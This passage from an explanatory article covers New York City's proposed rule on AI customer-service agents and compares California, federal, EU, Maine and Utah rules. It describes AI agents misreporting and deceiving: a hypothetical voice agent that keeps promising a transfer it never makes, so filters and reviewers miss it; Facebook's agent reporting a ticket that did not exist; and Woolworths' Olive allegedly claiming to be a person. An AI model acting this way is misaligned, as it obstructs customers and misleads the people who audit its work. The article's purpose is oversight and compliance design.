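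Companies that broke the rule would owe restitution to the customers they harmed, plus fines of $525 for a first violation, $1,050 for a second and $3,500 for each one after that. The total would depend on how the department counts violations. A company whose faulty system trapped 1,000 callers would be fined $525 if the system counted as one violation, or about $3.5 million if each call counted separately.

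### A transfer that never happens

Suppose the customer with the late boots lives in Brooklyn and phones the shop after the rule takes effect. A recording tells her she is speaking to an automated agent. The agent refuses the refund and offers store credit, and three minutes into the call she says "agent". It says it will connect her but needs her order number first, then mishears the number twice. It says it is connecting her, plays music, and returns to ask how it can help. She asks again, the same thing happens, and she hangs up after 19 minutes.

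A toxicity filter would pass every sentence, and the agent offered to connect her, as the shop's policy requires. A reviewer who searched transcripts for wrongly refused transfers wouldn't find this call, because the agent never refused one.

The shop could argue that the presumption doesn't apply because customers can say "agent" to reach a person. That argument is weak if the transfer never works, since the step has to put the customer in a queue. Requiring an order number first also means that reaching a person takes more than a single step. The shop has a better argument if the transfer fails only for callers whose order numbers the voice agent mishears, because most customers can still reach a person. The department could still object that the shop repeatedly and unreasonably gave this customer useless responses, but it would need evidence of what happened on her call.

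### What the records would show

Companies' logs would have to show whether customers reached a person or only joined a queue or received an alternative, according to Brinsa's website, Chatbots Behaving Badly. At least once a year, companies would also have to count the interactions resolved without a transfer and those involving a customer who had used the system in the previous 72 hours.

The table applies these logs to the Brooklyn call and three variations of it.

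| What happened to the customer | What the logs would show | What they could miss |
|---|---|---|
| The agent kept promising a transfer | She didn't reach a person, join a queue or get an alternative | How many times she asked |
| She joined the queue and gave up | She joined a queue | Whether the estimated wait was realistic |
| An employee answered but couldn't approve an exception | She reached a person | Her problem remained unsolved |
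| She left a message and nobody called back | She received an alternative | The missing callback |

The logs would expose the original call only if the software took the entries from the phone system. If the language model wrote them, it might record a transfer that never happened, as Facebook's agent reported a ticket that didn't exist.

The 72-hour count would include the customer if she called again the next day, but not if she gave up or waited four days. The software would also have to recognise her, which is difficult if the agent failed to identify her on the first call. Matching phone numbers would catch many repeat calls, but not one made from a friend's phone. The count also includes satisfied customers who call about something else, so the shop would have to find out why people called back before treating a high number as a sign of failure.

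Counting resolved calls is harder still. Many companies track containment, the share of conversations that never reach an employee, and by that measure the 19-minute call was a success. The city's draft calls for a count of resolved interactions instead. Somebody has to decide which calls qualify, and asking callers isn't reliable, as the VAmoS Energy test showed.

The shop could check whether the order record shows the promised credit or refund, and have people review a sample of the other calls. Suppose the agent marks 8,000 calls a month as resolved, and reviewers find that 30 of 200 chosen at random were not. The number of unresolved calls is probably between about 800 and 1,600, which is far too many for the shop to report all 8,000 as resolved.

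Brinsa is mainly concerned that the logs wouldn't show whether the person who answered could fix the problem. A company could comply by staffing the queue with employees who take complaints but can't reverse a charge. To detect this, the shop could open a case for every transferred call, close it only when a supervisor or the refund software records a decision, and count the cases still open after a week.

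### Arguments for and against the rule

Levine argues that companies have used technology to ignore complaints and obstruct refunds, and that AI will make this worse. He wants other cities and states to copy the rule. Protect Borrowers, which supports the proposal, reports in *NYC Proposes Rule Banning AI Chatbot Abuses* (2026) that the city also cited research by the group and Columbia Law School's Center for Law and the Economy.

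One anonymous commenter described yelling at a pharmacy's AI phone system for more than four minutes just to leave a message about a prescription, and would have been content with voicemail. The comment is a good argument for allowing alternatives to a live conversation, but under the proposal the pharmacy could offer an email address instead of voicemail.

The city's case rests mainly on financial harm, including billing errors, unauthorised charges and refunds that customers can't obtain. It cites a 2023 survey by the research company Gartner, in which customers who used a chatbot got 58% of returns and cancellations resolved but only 17% of billing disputes. Disputes may be harder for a machine because someone often has to decide whether to make an exception. But most of those chatbots probably didn't use large language models, given the survey's date, and the survey didn't cover phone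 agents. Only 8% of the customers surveyed had used a chatbot in their most recent customer-service interaction, so the figure for billing disputes may come from few people.

The obvious objection for businesses is cost, since easy access to a person can bring back phone queues, as it did at Gordon House. New York's proposal partly addresses this by letting companies offer an alternative when the queue is unreasonably long, but they would still need employees to answer customers' messages. The Federal Communications Commission's 2026 proposal to limit companies' use of foreign call centers could also make those employees more expensive.

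The US Chamber of Commerce, the country's largest business lobby, has raised other objections to Colorado's draft rules on chatbots and automated decisions, and businesses could raise the same ones in New York. Writing for the Chamber in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, Crenshaw (2026) complains that Colorado hasn't estimated what compliance would cost. The rules are due to take effect on 1 January 2027, shortly after the final text appears. Colorado's attorney general has promised to concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations", but Crenshaw points out that this promise isn't binding. The Chamber wants at least twelve months to comply, a grace period, or staged deadlines.

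It also calls for companies to have a chance to correct a fault before they face a penalty. That would be fair to a shop whose transfers broke after a software update, provided it fixed them promptly. But companies would have little reason to look for broken transfers themselves if they could always wait for a warning.

### A right to a person in California

California has already passed a law with much the same aim as New York City's proposal, which New York officials call the first of its kind in the country. From 1 January 2027, businesses in California must try to connect a customer to a person within 15 minutes or call back, according to PYMNTS's *California Puts a 15-Minute Clock on AI Customer Service Handoffs* (2026). Slashdot's *California To Chatbot-Weary Customers* (2026), quoting Ars Technica, says the business can instead schedule the conversation within one business day.

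MATR's *Proposed Calif. law prioritizes human customer service agents over AI* (2026) describes California's Assembly Bill 1609, which that summer covered only companies with at least $500 million in annual revenue. If the final law kept that threshold, most small businesses would be exempt.

A fixed deadline is easier to apply than New York's test of what is reasonable. The customer in Brooklyn first asked for a person three minutes into the call and hung up at 19 minutes, a wait of 16 minutes. A large Californian company that treated her this way would have missed the deadline unless it arranged a conversation within one business day. The software should measure the wait from her first request, not from when the agent understands her order number.

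### Consent and disclosure

Neither of these measures covers calls that companies make to customers. In February 2024, the Federal Communications Commission ruled that AI-generated voices count as "artificial" under the Telephone Consumer Protection Act, a federal law on automated calls. A company generally needs a person's consent before calling with such a voice, except in an emergency, and the person can sue for $500 per unlawful call. These rules don't affect support lines that customers call themselves.

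The law on automated calls would matter if the shoe shop promised a callback and had its voice agent make the call. The customer's request probably counts as consent to that call, but not to a sales call the following week. The dialling software should therefore check the record of her consent before placing a call. A rule in the system prompt would come too late, because the agent starts talking only after the call has been placed.

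The European Union's AI Act requires disclosure but gives customers no right to speak to a person. Under Article 50, companies that provide AI systems meant to interact directly with people must design them so that those people know they are dealing with AI, unless this is already obvious. The Act set this duty to begin on 2 August 2026. On phone calls, a company would be unwise to rely on the exception for obvious cases, since a synthetic voice can sound human and the caller has no visual cues.

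Sundaram notes that several US states also require bots to disclose that they aren't human. Maine requires a clear notice if a consumer could otherwise mistake a chatbot for a person, and its law covers spoken conversations. Utah requires a company to disclose its use of generative AI when a customer clearly asks. An agent that told a caller it was a real person, as one customer's family alleged Woolworths' Olive did, would break Utah's rule.

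| Duty | Status in early December 2026 | Practical guardrail |
|---|---|---|
| New York City: disclosure, a route to a person, and records | Proposed | A recorded notice, a direct transfer, and logs taken from the phone system |
| California: a person within 15 minutes or a scheduled conversation | Starts on 1 January 2027 | A timer that starts at the first request |
| US federal law: consent to calls with an AI voice | In force | A consent check before dialling |
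| EU AI Act: disclosure of AI | In force | A recorded notice at the start |
| Maine: notice when a consumer could be misled | In force | A recorded notice at the start |
| Utah: disclosure when a customer asks | In force | A fixed, truthful answer |

A recorded notice is the easiest of these to get right. But the agent may stop the recording if the caller talks over it, so the software should either finish the notice or play it again. Testing for Utah's rule also needs to cover different wordings, since a caller might ask "Are you a robot?" or "Is there a real person there?"

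The transfer should depend on the language model as little as possible. If the caller presses 0, the phone system can put her straight into the queue without waiting for the model to trigger the transfer or collect an order number. The shop should also accept spoken requests, for callers who can't use a keypad.
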